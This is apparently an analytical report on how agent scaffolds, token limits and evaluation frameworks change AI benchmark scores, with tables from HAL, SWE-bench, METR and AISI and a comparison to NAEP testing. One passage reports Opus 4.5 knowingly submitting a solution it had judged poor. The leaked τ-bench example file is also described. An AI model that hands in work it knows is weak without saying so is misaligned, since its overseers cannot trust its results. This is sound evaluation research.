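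Other companies have published ARC-AGI-3 scores from their own scaffolds. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the company's open-source agent toolkit. The model's official score is 30.16%. The two scores may not come from the same games, because an outside team would normally have access only to the public ones. A team that can replay those games during development may also fit its scaffold to them. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 can do much better than 30% with more help, but it can't be compared with either of Astra's scores.

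### Bug fixing on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to test many models and scaffolds with one evaluation framework. Their paper covers 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, they ran most models under both SWE-agent and their own HAL Generalist Agent. The generalist uses the same general-purpose prompts and tools on every benchmark and is built with the smolagents library. These are some of the results:

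| Model and reasoning effort | SWE-agent, % | Generalist, % | Gap, points | Cost, SWE-agent | Cost, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | 54 | 6 | 48 | $259 | $87 |
| o4-mini, high | 50 | 2 | 48 | $248 | $32 |
| o3, medium | 46 | 0 | 46 | $483 | $586 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 2 | 42 | $394 | $52 |
| GPT-5, medium | 46 | 12 | 34 | $163 | $58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 54 | 24 | 30 | $389 | $73 |
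| Claude Opus 4.1, none | 54 | 42 | 12 | $1,790 | $478 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 54 | 46 | 8 | $1,600 | $400 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 6 | −6 | $4 | $147 |

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites HAL for gaps of 34 points for GPT-5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini, and the HAL paper confirms both. It also cites HAL for a 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 68% to 34%, but the HAL paper's results for this benchmark don't include that model. The figure may come from HAL's website, which the team keeps updating.

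Each score comes from one run of 50 tasks. If the noise is similar to Qwen Code's, the 8-point gap for Opus 4.1 could be chance, but the gaps of 30 points or more could not. The scaffold also changes how the models rank: o4-mini at low effort ties with Opus 4.1 for first place with SWE-agent, but solves 3 tasks to Opus 4.1's 21 with the generalist scaffold.

The two scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools, file editing and control loop, so the results can't show which part caused the gap. Spending may account for some of it, since the generalist usually cost much less. But spending doesn't explain the gap for o3, which cost more with the generalist and solved no tasks. Its runs clearly didn't crash at the start, so a mismatch between the model and the scaffold seems more likely than a shortage of budget. By contrast, SWE-agent's run with DeepSeek R1 cost $4 for all 50 tasks, which suggests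 that most attempts ended early.

On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, o4-mini at high effort scored higher with the generalist scaffold (35.6%) than with the benchmark's own (26.7%). The 48-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much scaffolds affect o4-mini's scores in general.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that task-specific scaffolds consistently beat the generalist scaffold. The task-specific scaffolds won 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. The conclusion holds for the benchmarks in the main analysis but not for GAIA, which the researchers left out because they had not run every model. In the GAIA results, which are in the paper's appendix, the generalist won six of nine comparisons against Open Deep Research, a scaffold built for research questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort scored 64.2% with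 the generalist and 35.8% with Open Deep Research.

### Web browsing with two specialised scaffolds

A general scaffold may be weak at bug fixing. HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, avoid this problem because both scaffolds were designed for web browsing. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls a browser through an automation library.

| Model and reasoning effort | SeeAct, % | Browser-Use, % |
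|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| o3, medium | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, none | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none | 28.3 | 38.3 |

GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.6 points with SeeAct and trails it by 8.0 with Browser-Use. This reversal is stronger evidence than those in the SWE-bench grid of nine scores. The total swing is 13.6 points, which is more than two standard deviations even if run noise were at its maximum. However, live websites can change between runs, which might have favoured one scaffold.

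Kapoor and colleagues summarise the pattern as Claude models doing better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models doing better with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 6 points higher with Browser-Use. The three OpenAI models that did better with SeeAct are all reasoning models and GPT-4.1 is not, so the pattern may have more to do with reasoning than with the developer.

HAL's scores may also understate what some OpenAI models can do, whichever scaffold was used. HAL's scaffolds called OpenAI's models through the older completions API, which Kapoor and colleagues list as a limitation and plan to change. OpenAI advises against using that API and attributes several surprisingly low benchmark scores to scaffolds that drop reasoning.

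### Test answers inside a scaffold

Kapoor and colleagues first ran τ-bench's airline tasks with the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official code repository. A few-shot agent includes worked examples in its prompt. This one loaded its examples from a file that contained actual tasks from the test set, so any model run with this scaffold had seen part of the test.

The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on the runs when they discovered the leak using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches records of agent runs for specified behaviour. They discarded the results and reported only scores from the generalist scaffold.

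The file of examples was part of the scaffold, and readers cannot tell from a model's name or a benchmark's version that an evaluator used it. Other people may have published τ-bench scores with the same agent. Readers can identify the affected scores only if each evaluator recorded which scaffold and example file they used.

The run records also showed scaffolds and benchmarks giving models conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells the agent to leave the answer blank if it can't find the information. HAL's scaffold instead told it to give an answer along with a flag set to "false". Models sometimes put an explanation in the answer field, which the scorer marked as wrong rather than as an abstention.

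### SWE-bench scores from developers' own scaffolds

Scaffold gaps on the larger SWE-bench tests are smaller than HAL's largest gaps, but still large enough to reorder leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* collects several of them:

| Benchmark | Model | Scores or gap |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% with the shared SEAL scaffold, 55.4% with Claude Code |
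| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% with SWE-agent, 72–75% with xAI's own scaffold |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | up to 11 points between scaffolds |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 points between scaffolds |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. The words "up to" are important here because the gap between the best and worst scaffold tends to grow as an evaluator tries more of them.

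The SWE-bench Pro figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph. With the shared scaffold, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 points. Moving Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. This suggests that the choice between these two scaffolds can matter more than the choice among the leading models. The paper goes further and infers that scaffolds matter about twice as much as models, but the comparison again covers only closely matched models, the top six in a ranking.

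The paper also reports that adding one search tool, WarpGrep, put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and calls this a visible interaction between model and scaffold. By its figures, the tool added between 2.1 and 2.2 points to every model. Such similar gains could change the order only if the two models were within about 0.1 points of each other. Otherwise, the reversal must come from comparing MiniMax with the tool against Opus without it, which would not be evidence of an interaction.

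In two of the four rows, the higher score comes from a scaffold made by the model's own developer. A developer can tune its scaffold to its model, allow longer runs, and try several configurations before choosing which score to publish, and it has little reason to publish a low one. Such gaps therefore probably overstate the difference between two scaffolds picked without knowing the results. The developer's score is still useful as a lower limit on what the model can do, provided that the developer reports it honestly and the agent solved the tasks legitimately.

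### Causes outside the scaffold

Two evaluators can also get different scores with the same model name and an identical scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues ran into several causes while they were building HAL:

- Together AI, which hosts open models, began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day of its release.
- OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy.
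- When a provider refused requests because too many had arrived at once, some agents failed without reporting an error, and the evaluation framework counted those tasks as wrong answers.

The last problem is more likely when an evaluator runs many tasks in parallel, so the same scaffold could score lower in a fast evaluation than in a slow one. The machine can also affect the score. HAL can run each task on a local computer, in a container with fixed processor and memory limits, or on its own virtual machine. If a project's tests need more memory than the container allows, the agent can fail even if its patch is good. On a slow machine, the agent can do less before it reaches a fixed time limit.

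Such problems are common enough to affect comparisons. On three HAL benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in the scaffold or environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that removing an obstacle might only have exposed the next error. Finding out would require replaying each run from the point of failure.

A score gap between two leaderboards is not necessarily caused by the scaffolds, even if they are known to differ. To separate the causes, an evaluator also needs to know which host served the model, at what precision, and what kind of machine the agent ran on.

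## Re-measuring old models after a scaffold change

Leaderboard readers can compare only published scores, but an evaluator can rerun an old model. When a new model and a new scaffold arrive together, testing the old model under the new scaffold supplies one of the missing scores. This test is called a bridge run, a term borrowed from school testing.

### Splitting a 20-point rise

Suppose an evaluator once reported 40% for an old model and now reports 60% for a new model under a new scaffold. The full grid would look like this (the figures are invented):

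| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 46 | 60 |

If the old model scores 40 with the old scaffold and the new model scores 60 with the new one, a bridge run of the old model with the new scaffold can split the 20-point rise. If that run scores 50, the scaffold change added 10 points and the model change added the other 10.

The 46 comes from running the new model under the old scaffold. It shows that the new model leads by 6 points under the old scaffold and 10 under the new one, which is an interaction of 4 points:

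```
(60 − 50) − (46 − 40) = 4
```

If the evaluator had measured the 46 instead of the 50, the same rise would have split into 6 points for the model and 14 for the scaffold. Both splits are correct, but they measure different things. The bridge run shows how much better the new model is under the scaffold now in use, which is usually what people want to know. The 46 is needed to show how much the new scaffold helps the new model.

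### The error of a bridge comparison

The score from a bridge run is noisy, like any other score. If it is 3 points too high by chance, the scaffold's estimated effect will be 3 points too high and the model's 3 points too low, while the total stays at 20.

Let n be the number of tasks, k the number of runs under each scaffold, and v the average over tasks of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a task. On a fixed set of tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores is:

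```
√( 2v / (n·k) )
```

The interaction combines four scores, so 4v replaces 2v. With v = 0.0615, the value estimated earlier for Qwen Code, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

| Test | Difference between two scores | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 2 runs | ±6.9 | ±9.7 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run | ±3.1 | ±4.3 |
| 500 tasks, 5 runs | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |

With 50 tasks run twice, the scaffold effect in the example would be 10 ± 7 points. That would show that the scaffold helped, but not whether it contributed more than the new model did. A 4-point interaction would be hard to detect with one run of 500 tasks, though five runs should be enough. Other agents may be noisier than Qwen Code, and at the maximum v of 0.25, every margin would be about twice as wide.

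Repeating only the bridge run has limited value because the old score still has its own error. If that score came from one run of 500 tasks, the margin can't fall below about ±2.2 points, however often the evaluator repeats the bridge run.

These margins apply only to the tasks in the test. A scaffold may help on some tasks and hurt on others, so a different sample would give a different average effect. If s is the standard deviation of the scaffold's true effect across tasks, the standard error for tasks of the same kind in general becomes:

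```
√( s²/n + 2v / (n·k) )
```

More runs shrink only the second term. If the new scaffold raises the chance of success by 50 points on 30% of tasks, lowers it by 50 points on 10%, and makes no difference to the rest, the average effect is again 10 points, and s is 0.3. With 50 tasks run twice, the margin grows from ±7 to ±11 points, and even unlimited runs of those 50 tasks would leave it at ±8.

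### METR's change of tasks, framework and scaffold

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, provides a well-documented set of bridge runs (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its time horizon estimates.

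METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. At the same time, it moved from its own evaluation framework, Vivaria, to Inspect. Its agent scaffolds changed less. In a follow-up note on coding scaffolds, METR (2026) explains that it mainly used Triframe and Modular before the move, and Triframe and ReAct after it. It describes Modular as very similar to ReAct.

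METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, from 289 to 320. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. To find out how much of this came from the framework, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both frameworks, and three of them on the new tasks under both. The horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
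|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

For o3, the effect of each change again depends on the order of the steps. Changing the tasks first raises its horizon by 23%, and then changing the framework raises it by another 3%. Changing the framework first lowers it by 17%, and then changing the tasks raises it by 53%.

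METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise caused most of the changes, and that the framework contributed relatively little. Results from the three models tested on the new tasks support this. But on the old tasks, the move to Inspect changed individual horizons by between −35% and +34%, which isn't small, although much of it could be noise. GPT-5 was not among the five models, so it is unknown how much of its 55% rise came from the framework and scaffold.

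METR also compared the two frameworks task by task with a paired test, which controls for task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. If the frameworks were equivalent, two or more significant results out of five would occur only about 2% of the time. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The bridge runs can't separate the scaffold's effect from that of the rest of the framework, because both changed at the same time.

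The confidence intervals on the horizons would have hidden this result. GPT-4o's intervals overlapped heavily, at 4.2 to 18.1 minutes under Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes under Inspect. These intervals include the variation from sampling new tasks as well as from new runs, so they are too wide for comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks.

The new version also shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a growth rate about 26% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and the two trends are also based on slightly different sets of models.

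From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew about 26-fold by the old estimates and 61-fold by the new ones. Combining GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one would give 40-fold growth.

### Version numbers at Epoch AI and SWE-bench

Epoch AI runs its own tests on SWE-bench Verified and keeps a public list of changes. The 12 February 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes version 2.0.0, a major upgrade of the scaffold, environments and token limits. Epoch AI re-ran what it calls key models, and their scores improved significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards.

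The re-runs keep models comparable within the new version. But because the three changes were made together, the re-runs show the effect of the whole upgrade, not of the scaffold alone. For example, a higher token limit could have let some runs finish that the old limit would have cut off.

Epoch AI has since made three smaller updates, including an upgrade to Inspect, and expects none of them to affect existing scores. That prediction may well be right, but Lin and colleagues' editing agent was poor at predicting which tasks its changes would break.

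Another update, version 2.0.2, added new versions of OpenAI's own patching and shell tools for models released after GPT-5.1. It couldn't change existing scores, because Epoch AI had not yet tested any of the models it applied to. It could still affect comparisons, because an OpenAI model tested before the update and one tested after it may have used different tools, even though both scores belong to version 2. The evaluator therefore has to check whether new models receive the same scaffold as old ones, as well as whether old scores remain valid.

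SWE-bench had a similar break when mini-SWE-agent moved from version 1 to version 2. SWE-bench's maintainers list the release used for each score on their shell-only leaderboard and warn that scores from the two versions may not be comparable. Version 1 reads commands from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling. The default temperature also changed, from zero for models that supported it to the provider's default.

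A single correction for all models would probably fail here, because models differ in how temperature affects them, as Bjarnason and colleagues found, and in how well they write commands as plain text. An evaluator would need a bridge run for each model whose old score they wanted to use.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

School testers met the same problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American students. Its 1986 reading results showed large drops since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that officials found the drops unbelievable because 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, and no other test showed a similar decline. Officials even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a test day had upset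 the students.

*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the anomaly. It could not rule out the changes that NAEP had made to the assessment, and concluded that the existing data could not show how large their effect was. Testing a new model only under a new scaffold creates the same problem, because a score needed to measure the scaffold's effect is missing.

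In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of students. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the results. They showed that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The large drop in the 1986 results probably arose because students saw the 1984 questions in a different context. The questions had moved to other places in the booklets and had different questions around them (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*).

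The parallel with scaffolds is close, because the questions stayed the same while their presentation changed. Even after the bridge, Zwick and colleagues considered the results not fully understood, and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend report. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that Jeanne Chall of Harvard, a member of an expert panel, had earlier argued that the declines were real.

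NAEP could not re-test the nine-year-olds of 1984 because they had grown older, so it gave the old test to new students. The equivalent in the invented grid is the 46, the result for the new model under the old scaffold. Running that combination is the obvious alternative when an old model is no longer available.

### Starting a new series or bridging to the old one

One safe policy is never to compare scores across scaffold versions. This requires no correction and no assumption about how different models respond to a change. But each new version then starts with no earlier scores, so the evaluator has to re-run every old model that should appear in the new series.

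Re-running old models is slow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model takes six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in all, and typically at least one or two weeks. At that rate, re-running all 33 models one after another would take seven to fifteen months. Some of the work would go faster the second time, and METR could test several models in parallel, but re-running all 33 would still take far longer than re-running two or three.

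Some changes don't require new runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis that had affected its measurements, so the January horizons given above are not its latest. An evaluator who has kept the result of every run can make such a correction, or drop tasks, by recalculating. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and calculated that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score on SWE-bench's own leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. A scaffold change requires new runs because it alters what the agent does.

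An evaluator could also avoid new versions by keeping one scaffold for years. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how NAEP similarly split after the anomaly into a main assessment that could change and a trend assessment that kept the same questions and procedures. This preserved the trend but required running two programmes. Even unchanged questions can start to measure something else. A question about acid rain became easier, presumably because the subject was in the news and not because students knew more science. What a fixed scaffold measures can also change, because developers train new models on newer styles of tool calling.

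Bridge runs cost less than a complete re-run, but each one measures the scaffold's effect on only one model, and that effect may not apply to others. Across the five models that METR ran on the old tasks, horizons fell by about 6% on average when the framework changed, but a 6% correction would have been wrong by tens of per cent for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

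NAEP adjusts its scores by a bridge estimate and continues the old trend line. When it updated its trend assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side, and the results differed by only a few points. This adjustment is more reasonable for NAEP than for capability evaluations, because successive national samples of students resemble each other much more than models from different developers do.

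An evaluator who can do only a few bridge runs should start with the model that the new one will be compared with, usually the previous leader. Adding a weaker model and one from another developer would give some idea of how much the effect of the scaffold change varies. The evaluator also needs to check the new setup for faults. When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds in early 2026, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. If uncorrected, this fault would have made the scaffolds look weaker than they were.

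Providers sometimes change the model they serve under a given name, as Together AI did with DeepSeek R1, so a bridge run today may not test quite the same model that produced last year's stored score. NAEP avoids this kind of problem by running the old and new procedures at the same time. An evaluator can do the same by running the old model under both scaffolds in the same week, at twice the cost.

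### Models that nobody can run any more

Bridge runs are impossible once a provider withdraws a model, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 models. Other models were too far behind the best ones to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold's tool calling. METR kept its old estimates for those three and combined them with the new series. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but no bridge runs support the earliest part of that trend.

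METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the models. It used Vivaria, the old framework, for these runs, so the two models' estimates combine new tasks with the old framework. If GPT-4-32k-0314 is the model listed as GPT-4 0314 in METR's results, the 35% fall in its estimate must come from the new tasks and noise, not from the move to Inspect.

An evaluator who misses the retirement date can still run the new model under the old scaffold, as NAEP did with its old test, but only if the old setup still works. Epoch AI notes that the packaged environments for SWE-bench tasks download outside software during the build. Two builds from the same instructions can therefore differ, and a build fails if a package is no longer available. Saving the built environments along with the scaffold avoids both problems.

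Open-weight models are a more lasting solution, because an evaluator can store the weights and run the same model under every future scaffold. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this across 35 releases of Qwen Code. Evaluators can use such a model to detect that a scaffold update changed something, but not to correct a retired commercial model's scores.

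## What an elicitation claim needs from the scaffold record

Bridge runs compare two existing scaffolds, but some claims also cover scaffolds that nobody has built yet. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't break into a corporate network, but this argument fails if a better scaffold would let it do so. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. An elicitation claim is a claim that a score is close to that maximum under stated conditions.

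### Why a score is only a lower bound

If an agent breaks into a test network by legitimate means, the model can do it, at least with that scaffold. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the skill, but the scaffold may also have cut off a long command output, described a tool badly or ended the run too soon.

The same point can be written in terms of B(M, H), the average score of model M under scaffold H:

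```
highest B(M, H) among          highest B(M, H) among
the scaffolds tried       ≤    all allowed scaffolds
```

Each new scaffold can raise the left-hand side or leave it unchanged, but testing more scaffolds can't show that the two sides are equal, so the best score over all the scaffolds tried is still a lower bound. The right-hand side covers only "allowed" scaffolds because one that contained the answers or passed the work to a stronger model would push it towards 100% for any model. Evaluators therefore have to state which tools, budgets and outside help an elicitation claim assumes.

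Measured scores can also be too high. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good scaffolds, and run noise gives each score a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The best of the ten scores will be almost 4 points too high on average, because picking the highest score favors lucky runs. Rerunning the winning scaffold on new tasks removes this bias, but the published maximum can still be too low if nobody found the best scaffold.

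Results for individual tasks can give a tighter lower bound on what a model can do than averages. If two scaffolds each solve 50 of 100 tasks, with 20 in common, both score 50%, but the model has solved 80 different tasks. An attacker who could try both scaffolds and see which attempt worked would benefit from all 80.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task, even with the scaffold tested. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), ran each agent about eight times on each task. An agent that fails all eight attempts could still have a success rate of up to 31%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts.

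A safety argument based on inability therefore needs both a failed test and the premise that no relevant actor will get much more out of the model during the period the argument covers. The evidence for this premise is a record of how hard and how well the evaluators tried to elicit the capability.

Outside evaluators often have to take part of that evidence on trust. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR concluded that further development over the next six months would pose low risk for the threats it considered. It based this conclusion on its own tests, the model's reasoning traces, and OpenAI's assertions about several subjects, including elicitation. Readers can check such an assertion only if they have access to the record behind it.

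### How much better scaffolds have done

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an early estimate of the gap between a simple scaffold and a well-tuned one. The simple scaffold had a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

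The model is long out of date, but the 29-point gap shows how far below the known maximum a reasonable scaffold can fall. Not all of the gap would carry over to other work. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds for a benchmark often contain knowledge of it, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and retrying. These scaffolds also tend to give the model more computation.

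Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026, one for simple scaffolds and one for the best known. The forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They think the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into getting high scores on it. If they are right, an evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether a small gap means that little capability remains hidden or that few people have looked for a better scaffold.

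A year later, METR tested whether heavily developed commercial scaffolds would beat its own, since some readers had doubted its time horizons for that reason. For METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR had already tested Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose actions and other copies rate them before the best one runs.

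METR estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the horizons from many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also found no major improvements in earlier, smaller tests of the two products with other models.

The commercial scaffolds may have lost their advantage because people normally use them interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work for a user who wasn't there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Neither behaviour would do much harm if a person were watching.

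METR also checked whether Claude Code had needed more tokens. Raising the limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon. Other explanations remain. METR calls its adapted versions of the two products rough, and thinks prompting the agents not to give up early could help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might also use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, although METR doubts this would more than double the horizon.

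Even a doubling would equal more than four months of progress at the rate METR estimated in January 2026, when it found that horizons were doubling every 131 days. The test is good evidence that METR hadn't missed an easy gain available in two leading products, but weaker evidence about scaffolds designed to get the most out of these models on long tasks without a user.

### Token limits and repeated attempts

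An agent can also fail because the evaluator stopped it too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran each of six models on five benchmarks under one simple ReAct-style scaffold, raised the token limits, let the scaffold summarise old history, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. The table shows the average gain from the usual token limit to theirs.

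| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | AISI's limit, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

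The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and it varies widely between models. For SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain starting from the highest usual limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, that limit is 34 times the lowest usual one, so an evaluator who used the lowest could miss much more than 0.3 points.

On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing the model to resubmit added 14.4 points to its first-submission score, far more than the last 14 million tokens did. Across the five benchmarks, resubmission added between 6.4 and 17.3 points.

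Part of this gain depended on feedback. In one version of the experiment, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Both versions counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct.

Whether this scoring is fair depends on the claim. An attacker usually finds out whether an exploit worked, so feedback on each attempt is realistic in a cybersecurity test. Someone with an unsolved scientific question has no answer key, so if a model produces the right answer among ten wrong ones but can't identify it, the score greatly overstates how useful the model is to that person. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

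All six models on Terminal-Bench 2 were still improving when they reached AISI's limit of 10 million tokens, as were all ten models in an earlier AISI set of hacking exercises at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Evaluators who keep the token limit fixed may therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones. Starace's data also didn't generally support the idea that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds.

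McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve, because they didn't tune the scaffold for any benchmark. Where more tokens made little difference, a different scaffold might still have used them better.

### What the record has to contain

Kwa and colleagues are more open about elicitation effort than most. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. Kwa and colleagues treat the resulting horizons as reasonable lower bounds and acknowledge that proper elicitation can make a very large difference.

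Unequal effort could affect the trend as well as individual scores. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days. If the extra tuning had raised a model's horizon by half, the gain would have looked like about four months of progress. Such a gain would have made the trend steeper if the tuned models were among the newest, and flatter if they were among the oldest.

The number of weeks is also only a rough measure of how well someone searched. Elicitation takes skill, and two engineers could get quite different results from the same three weeks. One task in METR's test suite is to write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve as many competition programming problems as possible. METR rates the task as eight hours of work for a human expert and scores the result on 175 held-out problems. Time is even less informative when software does the searching, as in Lin and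 colleagues' experiment with automated scaffold edits.

A reader who wants to judge an elicitation claim therefore needs several entries in the record:

| Entry | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Every scaffold variant tried, with its version, including rejected ones | How wide the search was, and how much the best score owes to luck |
| Tasks used for tuning | Whether the scaffold may have learned the answers or quirks of particular tasks |
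| Separate tasks used for the final score | Whether the gain carries over to tasks that played no part in tuning |
| Staff time, computation and number of variants for each model | Whether each model had a similar chance to do well |
| Limits on tokens, time, turns and submissions, and any feedback given | The conditions under which a failure counts |
| Reason for ending the search | Whether scores had stopped rising or the evaluator ran out of time or money |

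Rejected variants are easy to leave out of the record because they don't affect the final score. But an evaluator who tried one prompt and one who tried forty can report the same best score, and the second has much better evidence that the model can't do more. Rejected variants also help the next evaluator, who can skip them or retry them with a newer model.

The record should also list the version each run used. In its comparison with Claude Code and Codex, METR added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left. METR disclosed in a footnote that it ran one of the 69 task families using a version that lacked these messages, because of a scoring problem. One family is unlikely to change the conclusion, but readers couldn't have checked this without the footnote.

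Comparing budgets requires a common unit, but published evaluations set limits in output tokens, turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate from their own runs that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens. Another scaffold might use far more or fewer tokens in the same number of turns. Storing the tokens, turns and time each run actually used would make such estimates unnecessary.

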